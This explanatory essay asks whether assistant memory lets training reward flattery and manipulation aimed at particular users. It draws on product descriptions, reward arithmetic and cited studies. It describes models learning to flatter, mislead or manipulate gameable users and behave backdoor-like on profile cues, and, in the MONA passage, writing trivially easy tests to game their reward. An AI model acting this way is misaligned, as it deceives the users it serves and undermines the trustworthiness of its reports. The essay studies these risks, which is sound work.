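# Whether persistent memory teaches AI assistants which users can be flattered or misled

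## How assistants remember users and how their answers are rated

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that a company trains first on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers and on answer ratings. Early versions kept no information between conversations. Most assistants now have persistent memory, which means the software stores information about a user after one conversation and supplies it to the model in later ones. A user profile is the stored text about one person, which may cover facts, preferences, beliefs and traits.

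Companies added memory to make answers more useful, and it often does, but it has also started a dispute about training. Training favours responses that get good ratings, and people sometimes give good ratings to answers that flatter or mislead them. A model that is given a description of the user might therefore learn to flatter the people who reward flattery and answer everyone else honestly. Some people think ordinary chat training gives a model little reason to do this, because conversations are short and the person rating an answer is usually not the person who asked the question. Others reply that memory tells the model what a short conversation doesn't reveal about the user, and that one short conversation is enough for training to reward using that knowledge. Both arguments depend on how memory and rating work.

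### From one conversation to the next

Suppose a user named Dana asks an assistant in March to help with a resignation letter. She mentions that she is leaving nursing to open a bakery and that she is tired of relatives who question the plan. In a step called extraction, a language model picks out what seems worth keeping and writes short notes, perhaps "Opening a bakery in September" and "Dislikes having the bakery plan questioned". The software then stores the notes with her account. In May, Dana opens a new conversation and asks whether 11 percent is a reasonable interest rate for a small business loan. The software retrieves her notes, or the ones that look relevant, and inserts them into the prompt, which is the whole text that the model receives. The model then bases its answer on both the notes and the question.

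Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) put this in symbols in *PersistBench*, a test of how models handle stored memories. The store for a user u is a set of statements, M_u = {m_1, ..., m_n}. When the user asks a new question q, the prompt is p = [M_u ‖ q], where the double bar means the two texts are joined end to end. The model then draws its response y from the probabilities it assigns to possible responses given p. In this design, the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, are the same for Dana as for the next customer, and only the prompt differs. So whatever a model learns in training about using notes is a general habit that applies to anyone whose notes look similar.

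Products vary at each step. In the simplest design, which Pulipaka and colleagues think is common, the software puts all its notes about the user into every new conversation. Some of their evidence is indirect, since it comes from people who got assistants to print their hidden instructions. Other systems use only a selection of the user's information. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that Google needed to do this because Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's software therefore picks out and condenses the pieces that seem relevant, a technique the company calls "context packing". If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, the model searches recent emails for the booking and past reservations for the user's tastes before answering.

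A stored note can affect an answer only if it is retrieved, so selection bears directly on the dispute. When Dana asks about a loan, the retrieval step might well fetch the note about the bakery and leave out the remark about her relatives. Extraction can also introduce errors, such as turning a receipt for a brother's birthday present into a note that the buyer loves heavy metal.

### What the main assistants store in late 2026

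Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files, content from connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was rolling out a version that curates memories from the chat history in the background, a process the company calls "dreaming". ChatGPT searches a user's history only when OpenAI's software determines that the context is likely to help. Users can read and correct a memory summary, though it may omit details that the assistant can still use.

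In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude to add notes to memory during a conversation instead of summarising the conversation after it ended, according to *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude keeps these notes in short files, one per topic, covering things such as the user's role, projects, colleagues and preferred style of communication. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory is on by default for individual plans, and that paying users can also have Claude search their old chats directly. By default, Claude does not store information about health, race, religious beliefs, politics or similar subjects, but users can allow it to. This default removes some of the most obvious material for telling people what they want to hear, but Claude can still store notes on how a person likes to be spoken to.

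Google's Gemini can draw on a wider range of sources. It turns past chats into what the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights". Users who opt in to a feature named Personal Intelligence can also let it use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history, according to Google. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes asking for tyres for the family minivan and getting suggestions that took account of road trips recorded in the family's photos. Google later added a page where users can see and edit what Gemini has stored. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported that the page was released in November, officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, and found that it also worked on a free account elsewhere.

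Meta AI saves details when a user asks it to or when its software recognises something relevant. It also personalises answers using age, gender and interests inferred from activity across Meta's products, including the advertisements a person views. In an example from Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), the assistant suggests a country music show and brunch for the weekend, based on the home location in a user's Facebook profile, recently watched videos of country singers and a saved detail that the user has a partner and two children. Microsoft's Copilot infers a user's job role, common tasks and the skills they want to improve. Microsoft lists work data from its Microsoft 365 office software among the sources for personalisation, and a separate setting lets Copilot use data from Bing, MSN and Edge. xAI's Grok gained memory in a test version in April 2025,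 but not at first in the European Union or the United Kingdom, according to MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025).

A profile can therefore hold much that the user never chose to tell the assistant, and even the notes that come from chats are mostly selected automatically. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people. The system had created 96 percent of the entries without an explicit instruction from the user. Many recorded goals, intentions and beliefs, and 28 percent contained information that European privacy law treats as sensitive. The sample is small and comes from the period of GPT-4o, an older model, so the exact shares may no longer hold. But newer designs automate more of the note-taking, so users are unlikely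 to write most of their own notes now.

### How training scores a response

Memory supplies information that a model can use when it answers, and training determines how it tends to use that information. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models. After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

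Suppose the model writes four answers to Dana's loan question and they score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, for an average of 0.55. In one common version of the method, training makes the last answer more probable and the other three less probable, each in proportion to its distance from the average. Repeated over many prompts, this raises the expected value of r(p, y), the reward r for giving response y to prompt p. Training uses only the scores, not the reasons for them, so if the best-scoring answer was both accurate and complimentary, training reinforces both qualities until other examples distinguish between them.

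The reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them, and notes that the relative weight of these signals shapes the result. One example is the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and the update made the model markedly more sycophantic.

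An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training assigns reward. In chat training it is often a single response to a prompt, scored by a person or an automated system. It can also be a conversation of several turns or, for a model that works as an agent, a long task with one score at the end. Consequences that arrive after the episode cannot change its score. If Dana accepts a bad loan and the bakery fails a year later, the rating from May stays the same. If praise brings her back to the assistant every evening, those visits don't affect the score for a single response either. But an episode can include information from before it began, so the prompt for a single answer in May can contain notes from March.

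The rater is whoever or whatever assigns the score. A paid annotator is someone the company or a contractor hires to compare or grade responses under written guidelines. Annotators typically have no stake in the answer. One who reads Dana's question gains nothing from hearing that the bakery is a brave idea. Because people cannot grade every response that training produces, companies commonly use the annotators' choices to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers the annotators would prefer. Google also has human reviewers look at a subset of real Gemini chats. They assess whether responses were low in quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this does not remove personal details the user typed.

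User feedback is a rating or reaction from the person having the conversation, such as a thumbs-up. Dana knows her own circumstances better than any annotator could, but she may not know whether 11 percent is a good rate, which is why she asked. Her rating will reflect how good the answer seemed to her at the time.

The third possibility is an automated judge. For code or mathematics, this may be a program that runs tests or checks a result. For open-ended answers, it is usually another language model that applies written criteria. The judge's scores depend on those criteria and on the information the company gives it. It could score a response higher for suiting Dana's hopes if it has her notes and an instruction to favour personal answers, but it cannot identify whose hopes an answer suits from the question and answer alone.

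The categories overlap in practice. A reward model trained on thumbs-up data is an automated judge that predicts users' approval. When studying flattery, whose approval the score reflects matters more than who or what produces it.

### Flattery, sycophancy, misleading and manipulation

Flattery is a narrower term than sycophancy, though people often use the two interchangeably. Flattery is excessive or insincere praise, such as telling Dana that her question is brilliant. Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or the user's interests do not warrant. Calling 11 percent a fair rate only because Dana seems set on the loan is sycophantic, even without a compliment. OpenAI used the word in this broad sense for its withdrawn update, which had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Deserved praise and agreement with someone who is right are not sycophancy.

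Pulipaka and colleagues define a special case, memory-induced sycophancy, in which a question calls for a neutral, factual answer but the response defers to beliefs or attributes in the user's stored notes. Their definition excludes good uses of memory, such as suggesting a recipe without meat when Dana's notes record that she is vegetarian. Their test also includes questions that a model can answer well only by using the notes. Memory-conditioned behaviour is a neutral term for any behaviour that changes with the user profile while the question stays the same, so it covers both the recipe and the flattering loan advice.

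A response misleads when it leaves the user with a false belief, whether through a false statement or a slanted choice of true ones. This can happen by mistake. For example, a model with outdated figures on business lending might mislead a user without pleasing them.

Manipulation is influence that wins a good rating, or achieves some other goal, by exploiting a person's weakness or ignorance. The assistant would be manipulating Dana if it used the note about her relatives to press on a sore point, telling her that anyone who doubts the loan is one more person who never believed in her. Manipulation can work through fear or guilt as well as praise. The definition concerns how the influence works and what it gains, so the model need not have a plan or understand what it is doing. Manipulation and sycophancy sometimes overlap. A falsely reassuring answer that earns a thumbs-up because Dana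 cannot check it also exploits her ignorance.

### Information, ability and reward

People arguing about memory and manipulation often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the model has information about the user, whether it can use that information to flatter or mislead them, and whether training rewarded it for doing so.

The information question is what the prompt contains about the user. According to the companies' general descriptions, assistants receive notes about users' work, relationships and preferences, and in some cases their beliefs. The notes available for any single answer depend on what the software extracted earlier and what it retrieved for that answer.

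To exploit Dana's notes, a model must infer that a person who resents being questioned will probably welcome reassurance about the loan, and then write reassurance that she finds convincing. Researchers can test this ability by giving a model a profile and instructing it to be as persuasive as possible. Success shows that the model can do this when instructed, but not whether it does so when Dana simply asks about interest rates.

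Ratings can teach a model to flatter some users and not others only if the training prompts contain notes or other clues about the user and the scores vary with those clues. For example, reassurance would have to score higher when the notes describe someone like Dana than when they describe someone who wants blunt advice. If raters reward reassurance equally in all cases, the model may learn to reassure everyone, which is sycophancy, but not aimed at particular users. An experiment in which an assistant agrees with Dana more often once it has her notes therefore shows that the notes changed its answers, but not that raters ever rewarded the change. The model could have picked up the same habit from human writing, or it could be following an instruction to personalize its answers.

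## The case that short, separately rated conversations keep manipulation out

People who find the risk of manipulation small think ordinary chat training rarely rewards a model for flattering some users and not others. Their argument has four premises:

1. The rater is a stranger to the model. A model cannot learn to exploit one person's weaknesses if it has no information about the person who scores its answer.
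2. An episode that ends with one response gives no credit for later effects on the user, such as growing trust or dependence.
3. A stored profile that the model reads after training changes its input and leaves its weights alone, so the profile cannot give the model a new goal.
4. Providers can train against sycophancy directly, by giving low scores to answers that flatter or mislead.

If all four hold, an assistant with memory has more information about its users but no learned tendency to use it against them. The full argument is a reconstruction. Researchers have defended parts of it, often in work on other risks, though some of them worry about manipulation overall.

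### Raters the model cannot identify

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated user ratings and found that the models learned to single out gameable users, the ones who give good ratings to responses that flatter, mislead or harm them. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on average across all annotators. They apply the same reasoning to automated judges.

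Suppose a flattering sentence in the answer to Dana's loan question raises the score by 0.3 with one annotator in ten and lowers it by 0.1 with the other nine. If the company assigns annotators at random, the expected change in score is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06, so training makes flattery rarer for everyone. A model that could recognise the annotators who reward flattery would do better by flattering only them, for an average gain of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 per answer. But nothing in the prompt identifies the annotator, so training cannot reinforce that strategy.

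By the same arithmetic, a model can still learn sycophancy that most annotators like. If six in ten gave an extra 0.2 for flattery and the other four took off 0.1, the expected change would be +0.08, and the model would learn to flatter everyone. Williams and colleagues think many of their findings may carry over to annotators, who also have limited information and make mistakes. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on annotators' ratings can lead models to mislead those annotators about factual and coding questions.

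Memory does not affect this premise as long as the notes describe the user and the annotator applies the same standard to every answer. The notes about Dana reveal nothing about the annotator. But an annotator who can see them might try to judge on Dana's behalf and score reassurance higher because the notes record that she dislikes being questioned. The scores would then vary with the notes even though the annotator is still a stranger. If Dana rates the answers herself, the notes describe the rater, so the premise fails.

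### When one person both asks and rates

After OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on training from human feedback, relayed a related point from the AI researcher John Schulman in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). Schulman's point is that it matters whether the person who wrote a prompt also chooses between the answers, and that few people have studied this. According to the passage, sycophancy "probably results" when the same person does both, especially when that person is the user.

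Lambert's remark makes sense, since a user often hopes for a particular answer and a separate annotator does not. Having someone other than the user rate the answers therefore seems to reduce sycophancy, which supports the view that short, separately rated conversations keep manipulation out. But the remark is an informed guess. Lambert offers no experiment that compares the two arrangements, and he treats the matter as an open research question in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

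Rating short conversations separately probably doesn't remove sycophancy entirely. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that people and reward models tended to prefer answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief, but sometimes chose convincing answers that confirmed it. Raters can therefore favor a well-written false answer even when they have no stake in the belief.

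Companies also cannot always separate the job of writing prompts from the job of rating answers. Williams and colleagues say that the main exception to their point about annotators arises when annotators hold conversations with the model, because they then reveal things about themselves that training can exploit. Their example is Anthropic's early work on Claude, in which an annotator chatted with the model and chose between two answers. If an annotator mentions a divorce in the third message, it becomes part of the prompt for the next answer, which the same annotator then rates. Lambert explains that this arrangement is hard to avoid because a conversation has to continue in real time, so collecting ratings over several turns is not really practical unless the person writing the prompts can also rate the answers.

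This exception does not depend on persistent memory, but without memory the model loses what it learned about the annotator when the conversation ends. If annotators used accounts with memory switched on, notes from Monday's session would describe the person giving ratings on Tuesday.

### No credit for later effects

In most reinforcement learning, a model takes a series of actions, and training raises the expected value of a sum of rewards:

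r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + ...

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be worth learning if it leads to better rewards later. Lambert's textbook explains that in standard chat training, the episode ends after one response, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the response. The sum therefore has a single term, r(p, y), so a response earns no credit for making later rewards more likely.

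A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* makes a general version of this argument. Rewards depend on what an AI did over a limited period, which the commenter says is currently "pretty small", so training should favour sneaky behaviour only to the extent that it pays off within that period. The commenter was discussing attempts to gain power, but flattery can pay off much faster, within a single response.

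Experiments support the claim that removing credit for later rewards changes what a model learns. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a model write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. The researchers then rewarded each step separately, adding an overseer's estimate of how useful the step would be later. The resulting model scored lower on its own tests but much higher on high-quality tests it had not seen. The method works only if the overseer's estimate does not depend on what happened afterwards, and when the researchers let it, the problem could return.

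Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot fix sycophancy in a single response. If an answer that matches the user's beliefs scores better than a true one, the model can learn to give it without any planning. They also show that a model trained this way still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval, for example by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

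A formal definition from *Agent Incentives* (2021) helps to show which effects on people a short episode rules out. The method is to draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it influences. A system has an "instrumental control incentive" over X if the diagram contains a path from the system's decision D through X to its reward U:

D → X → U

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts change users' opinions, which affect what users click on, so the system has an incentive to influence those opinions. It might promote posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. If the designers instead reward the system for predicted clicks that do not depend on the changed opinions, it no longer has an incentive to influence them.

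In chat training, a user's beliefs next month can't affect the score an annotator gives today, so training gives the model no reason to shape them. But the annotator's own impression of the answer does affect the score. If the user rates the answer herself, her impression just after reading it does too, and she may give a thumbs-up because the response reassured her. Keeping conversations short doesn't remove the influence of these immediate impressions.

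A model may also end up pursuing something other than what training rewards. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as one chat, from the period over which training actually pushes a model to optimise for consequences. The two may not match, so developers have to check the details of the training process. Even when they match, a model could learn a longer-term goal that happens to score well in the short term. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes and ending up with one whose goal is to maximise gold coins over all time. This example isn't evidence that chat models have such goals, but the possibility means that a short episode removes an incentive for longer-term goals without guaranteeing that a model won't learn them.

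Memory by itself does not make a rating given in May reinforce an answer given in March, so the argument about credit still holds. But the premise that conversations are short and rated separately describes less of training than it once did. Lambert notes that developers can also train on conversations of several turns and that recent methods put much more computing power into reinforcement learning.

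### Notes that leave the weights unchanged

Stored notes reach the model only as text in the prompt, even when they describe a person in detail. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt instructing a model to maintain a description of the user's personality of at most 20 sentences. The model's weights do not change when it writes or reads such a description. If training gave a model no tendency to exploit people, a user's profile does not train one into it. Some models also barely react to profiles.

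The premise is right about the weights, but a model's behaviour also depends on what is in its prompt. A model can learn a general habit, such as reassuring people who seem to resent criticism, that has no effect until a note provides the cue. Dana's assistant might then answer her differently once her notes appear in the prompt, even though its weights and goals haven't changed. Williams and colleagues compare such habits to a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only in response to a particular signal. They suggest that users could even train a model through their ratings, perhaps by accident, to behave harmfully only when it sees their own profile, for instance through a memory feature.

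The premise also holds only between training runs. If a company collects Dana's rating in May and uses the conversation to train its next model, her notes can become part of a training prompt and then influence the weights as well as the answer.

### Training against sycophancy directly

Providers can train models against behavior that raters like. OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, and Lambert quotes the company's explanation that its primary reward signal "had been holding sycophancy in check" until changes in the update weakened its influence. This supports the premise because it suggests that one part of the reward can restrain another. But the restraint has to outweigh the reward for flattery, so a penalty of 0.1 will not stop a model from learning to flatter if users' ratings add 0.2.

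Changing how a reward model scores answers can also help. *Towards Understanding* tested this by giving the reward model for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful responses. Answers chosen with this version were more truthful than those chosen with the ordinary one. The ordinary version had therefore been passing over more truthful answers that were available.

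Some researchers have developed methods specifically for memory. In an example from *Memadapter* (2026), the notes record that the user is a cardiologist. The user prefers treatment A, but evidence about the patient supports treatment B. The note may help the model decide how technical its explanation should be, but it should not affect which treatment the model recommends. The proposed method first uses what-if reasoning to find notes that could distort the answer. The model then reconsiders how much each note should count for the task and bases its final answer on the evidence.

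Providers can still train against sycophancy in assistants with memory, but it is harder. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of three popular memory systems, points out that most findings about sycophancy come from single conversations, so they may miss problems that appear only when a model has notes from earlier ones. A provider would need to check the same question with many different user profiles. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to invent enough test users to cover normal use completely.

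A provider can penalise only the sycophancy its raters and tests detect, and it can easily miss behaviour aimed at a few users. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models that had learned to manipulate users often scored about the same on standard sycophancy tests as before training. A good average score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model treats every user properly.

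## The case that memory lets training reward flattery of selected users

People who worry about memory argue that a model can learn a rule such as "when the notes look like this, flatter" without training on the same user twice. It can learn the rule from thousands of separate answers to different people, with one rating per answer. They can therefore accept that conversations are short, that a profile doesn't change the model's weights, and that a rating in May gives no credit to an answer in March.

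### One rule from many users

Suppose a company trains on users' own ratings and the training prompts include their notes. A retired plumber wants to sell his house to buy a boat, and his notes record that he hates being second-guessed. The model happens to write a reassuring answer, and he gives it a thumbs-up. A graduate student with a similar note asks whether her thesis is ready and also gives a reassuring answer a thumbs-up. A third user, whose notes record a preference for blunt advice, gives a reassuring answer a thumbs-down. Each episode ends with its rating, but all three ratings adjust the same weights. The model becomes slightly more likely to reassure people who dislike being second-guessed and slightly less likely to reassure people who prefer bluntness. When Dana asks about her loan, the model applies the habit it learned from the plumber and the student, even if she has never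 rated an answer.

For a prompt p that contains both the notes and the question, training favours the response y with the highest value of

E[r | p, y]

which is the average rating that y gets from users whose prompts look like p. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit: the learner sees some information, acts once and gets a reward for that action alone. A model that ignores the notes has to treat everyone who asks the same question alike. A model that uses them can choose the best-rated answer for each kind of user, so it can do at least as well on average. Williams and colleagues draw the same conclusion about a mixture of gameable and ordinary users. A model can get the highest possible reward only by treating the two groups differently.

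Training can therefore reward the assistant for flattering a rater it has never encountered, as long as the notes show what kind of person the rater is. The same process produces useful personalisation, such as meatless recipes for vegetarians. Both raise ratings, so training on ratings alone cannot distinguish a user's preferences from their weaknesses.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two percent of users are gameable, and all users rate answers from 0 to 1.

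| | Share of users | Rating for honesty | Rating for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 98% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gameable users | 2% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Without profiles, the model has to treat everyone alike. Honesty earns an average of 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788 and flattery earns 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.312, so training favours honesty, even towards gameable users. With profiles that identify gameable users perfectly, the model can flatter them and stay honest with the rest, which earns 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802.

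The gain of 0.014 is small because it is an average over all users. For a gameable user, flattery is rated 0.7 higher than honesty. The common training method described earlier compares each of the model's answers only with its other answers to the same prompt, so training pushes hard towards flattery whenever one of these users is asking. The company would see only a slight rise in its average rating, which would look like an improvement.

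Real profiles give uncertain evidence about a person. Let g be the probability that a user is gameable, given the notes. Flattery then has an expected rating of 0.9g + 0.3(1 − g), and honesty has 0.2g + 0.8(1 − g). Flattery has the higher expected rating when 1.2g > 0.5, or when g is above 5/12 (about 42 percent).

A 2 percent chance that a user is gameable means odds of 2 to 98, or 1/49, and the 42 percent threshold means odds of 5/7. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among gameable users than among ordinary ones. To reach the threshold, the evidence therefore needs a combined likelihood ratio of (5/7) ÷ (1/49) = 35.

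Suppose each cue in the notes is twice as common among gameable users as among other users. One cue raises the probability that a user is gameable from 2 percent to about 4 percent. Five independent cues multiply the odds by 2⁵ = 32, which raises the probability to just under 40 percent, so honesty still scores better. Six multiply the odds by 2⁶ = 64, which raises it to about 57 percent, so flattery scores better. Even then, 43 percent of the users the model flatters are ordinary users who would have preferred an honest answer.

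Memory matters because it lets an assistant combine cues from different sessions. Dana might reveal one or two in a conversation about a loan, and notes from earlier months could supply the others. The threshold also depends on how much ordinary users mind the flattery. If it is subtle enough for them to rate it 0.7 instead of 0.3, training rewards it once g exceeds 1/8, and three cues are enough.

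### How much evidence real profiles contain

Stored notes do contain the kind of material the example assumes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) found psychological information in 52 percent of the 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries mentioned earlier, which came from 65 people, or about 32 entries per person. One entry described a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. However, nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, while 14 percent recorded emotions and 11 percent beliefs. A desire can indicate which answer a person hopes for, but it is weaker evidence about whether the person would reward a false one.

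The cues in a profile are also often related. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes a small test in which models kept notes on two simulated users over eight rounds of conversation. Starting from three facts, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 accumulated more than 120 inferred attributes and rarely removed any, though the paper notes that its instructions to retain earlier attributes encouraged this growth. A profile like this can look much more informative than it is, because many of its entries may derive from the same remark. If 120 entries contain only three independent cues, the probability in the worked example rises to just 14 percent.

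Some inferences are wrong. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that participants in a study of real users' conversations said models had understood their political views about half the time. Errors and repetition weaken the incentive to target users, but they don't remove it. Training on ratings can reward targeted flattery as long as people with certain notes in memory tend to rate flattery higher, even if the model calculates no probabilities and describes those people incorrectly.

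The argument also requires that the company's training prompts contain profiles, that ratings differ between users, and that the model sometimes produce a flattering answer, which training can then reward.

### Training without profiles

Ratings cannot directly teach a model what to do with a profile if no training prompt contains one, but people reveal a lot within a single conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that, in simulated conversations, three models inferred users' gender and race from stereotyped hobbies, foods and other topics. For some groups, these inferences persisted even after the user stated a different identity. A model trained without memory could similarly learn to reassure people who complain about being doubted, and a stored note might later trigger the habit.

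Some evidence suggests such habits could partly carry over. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signalled users' age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways, including names, direct statements and past conversations. The models' average answers were strongly correlated across methods, but the differences between groups varied with the method. Very explicit cues had stronger effects than implicit ones. A habit learned from conversation might therefore become stronger when a note states the cue outright, though it might not take the same form.

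In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict what a model would infer about a user. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. For Llama 3.1, probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on other natural conversations and 0.72 on prompts that stated the user's traits, where 1 is perfect. Probes trained on stated traits scored 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Transfer therefore worked moderately well from conversations to stated traits, the direction that matters for memory.

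Probe results can be misleading, though. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined a widely discussed set of probes for users' age, gender, education and social status. It found that the wording of the conversations predicted these traits almost as well without a language model, so the probes' accuracy could not establish that the model had an internal representation of its user. Another experiment by Holmov and colleagues is less open to this objection because it changed the model's behaviour. When they altered Llama's internal estimate of the user's intent from hostile to harmless, refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98 to 62 percent.

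Models can also respond to details about a user in ways that nobody seems to have planned. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude a user's email address and a memory file with the person's name and professional background. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. For Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character at Anthropic, the drop was 5 points. The researchers doubt that companies trained these reactions deliberately. Claude's written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1 percent of trials, so reading it would rarely reveal the cause.

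These studies make carry-over plausible, but none tests it with flattery. To test it directly, researchers could train a model on ratings of conversations without memory, then add profiles and check whether the model flatters users whose profiles contain the cues it learned to respond to with flattery. If habits carry over, keeping profiles out of training would give only partial protection.

### Ratings that do not vary between users

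If everyone rates flattery the same way, a profile doesn't help the model choose whom to flatter. In the worked example, if paid annotators all applied the ordinary users' standard, honest answers would score 0.8 and flattering ones 0.3, whatever the notes contained.

Existing data suggest that the reward for agreement varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. For each dataset, it measured the share of choices in which the preferred answer validated the user's claim more than the alternative did, minus the share in which it validated the claim less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points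 in Community Alignment, where annotators came from five countries.

The differences were larger for some types of claim. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred less validation. Raters also favoured validating answers more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. This is close to the evidence needed to support the worry, because it links a visible cue about the user to a higher reward for agreement. However, ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for validation appeared when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the data to see whether it would learn the pattern.

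An automated judge could create the same variation if the company shows it the notes. In another experiment, the same researchers had Claude Opus write scoring criteria for 20 positive-sounding values chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The criteria for "user-centricity" rewarded answers that treated users as the authority on their own situation. After 1,000 training steps, small models trained on criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on criteria that favoured the opposite values. The experiment measured sycophancy in general, not flattery of selected users.

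Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, recalled that users of an early memory feature objected strongly to profile descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies", so the company hid the profiles. He said this led to training for extreme sycophancy, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*. The article presents this as a story about ChatGPT, but Willison (2025) notes that Parakhin was talking about Bing. Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, takes the remark to mean that models with memory would otherwise be much more critical of their users. If so, memory gave the company a reason to make the model flatter everyone. The story is one person's recollection, and it doesn't suggest that training singled out the users who liked flattery most.

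### When the model never tries flattery

Training can reinforce only the answers that a model produces. Suppose the model in the worked example flatters once in 1,000 answers, and training samples four answers to each prompt. A prompt from a gameable user then has about a 0.4 percent chance of producing at least one flattering answer. These users write 2 percent of prompts, so training could reward flattering them on about one prompt in 12,500.

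Meanwhile, ordinary users would give low ratings to flattering answers 49 times as often. Those ratings make flattery rarer for everyone until the model learns to tell the groups apart, and flattery could disappear before then. Whether it does depends on how early the model learns the cues and how often it flatters at the start.

But the model can move from honest answers to false ones in small steps. It might leave out one warning about the loan, get a slightly better rating, and leave out two the next time. Williams and colleagues started with a safety-trained model and relied on random variation in its answers to discover what users rewarded. They suggest their training method was good at finding small changes that raised the reward. They also suspect a note calling someone gullible can slow the process, because the model may take extra care with that person. If they are right, a harmless-looking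 note that correlates with gullibility could be a greater risk than one that calls the user gullible.

If the model never flatters gameable users, it stays honest with them even though their ratings would reward flattery. That protection can fail when the company makes another change, such as giving a later version a warmer style or sampling more answers per prompt. Either change would make flattering responses more likely to appear during training and be rewarded.

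### Other reasons to worry about memory

Herd (2025) is concerned with a different mechanism. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that an AI system that remembers its own conclusions can change how it pursues its goals. For example, a system meant to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or other AIs count as people, and then apply the same values very differently. In Dana's case, an assistant might record that she gets more done when nobody raises doubts, and then try to help her by leaving warnings out of its advice.

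This would be memory-conditioned behaviour that could mislead her. The assistant would not have learned it from ratings, so keeping profiles out of training or using neutral annotators would not prevent it. When Herd wrote the essay, agents were not yet competent enough to manage their own memories, and he proposed testing how their beliefs change in simulated text environments. Assistants now choose most of their notes themselves, which makes such tests more relevant.

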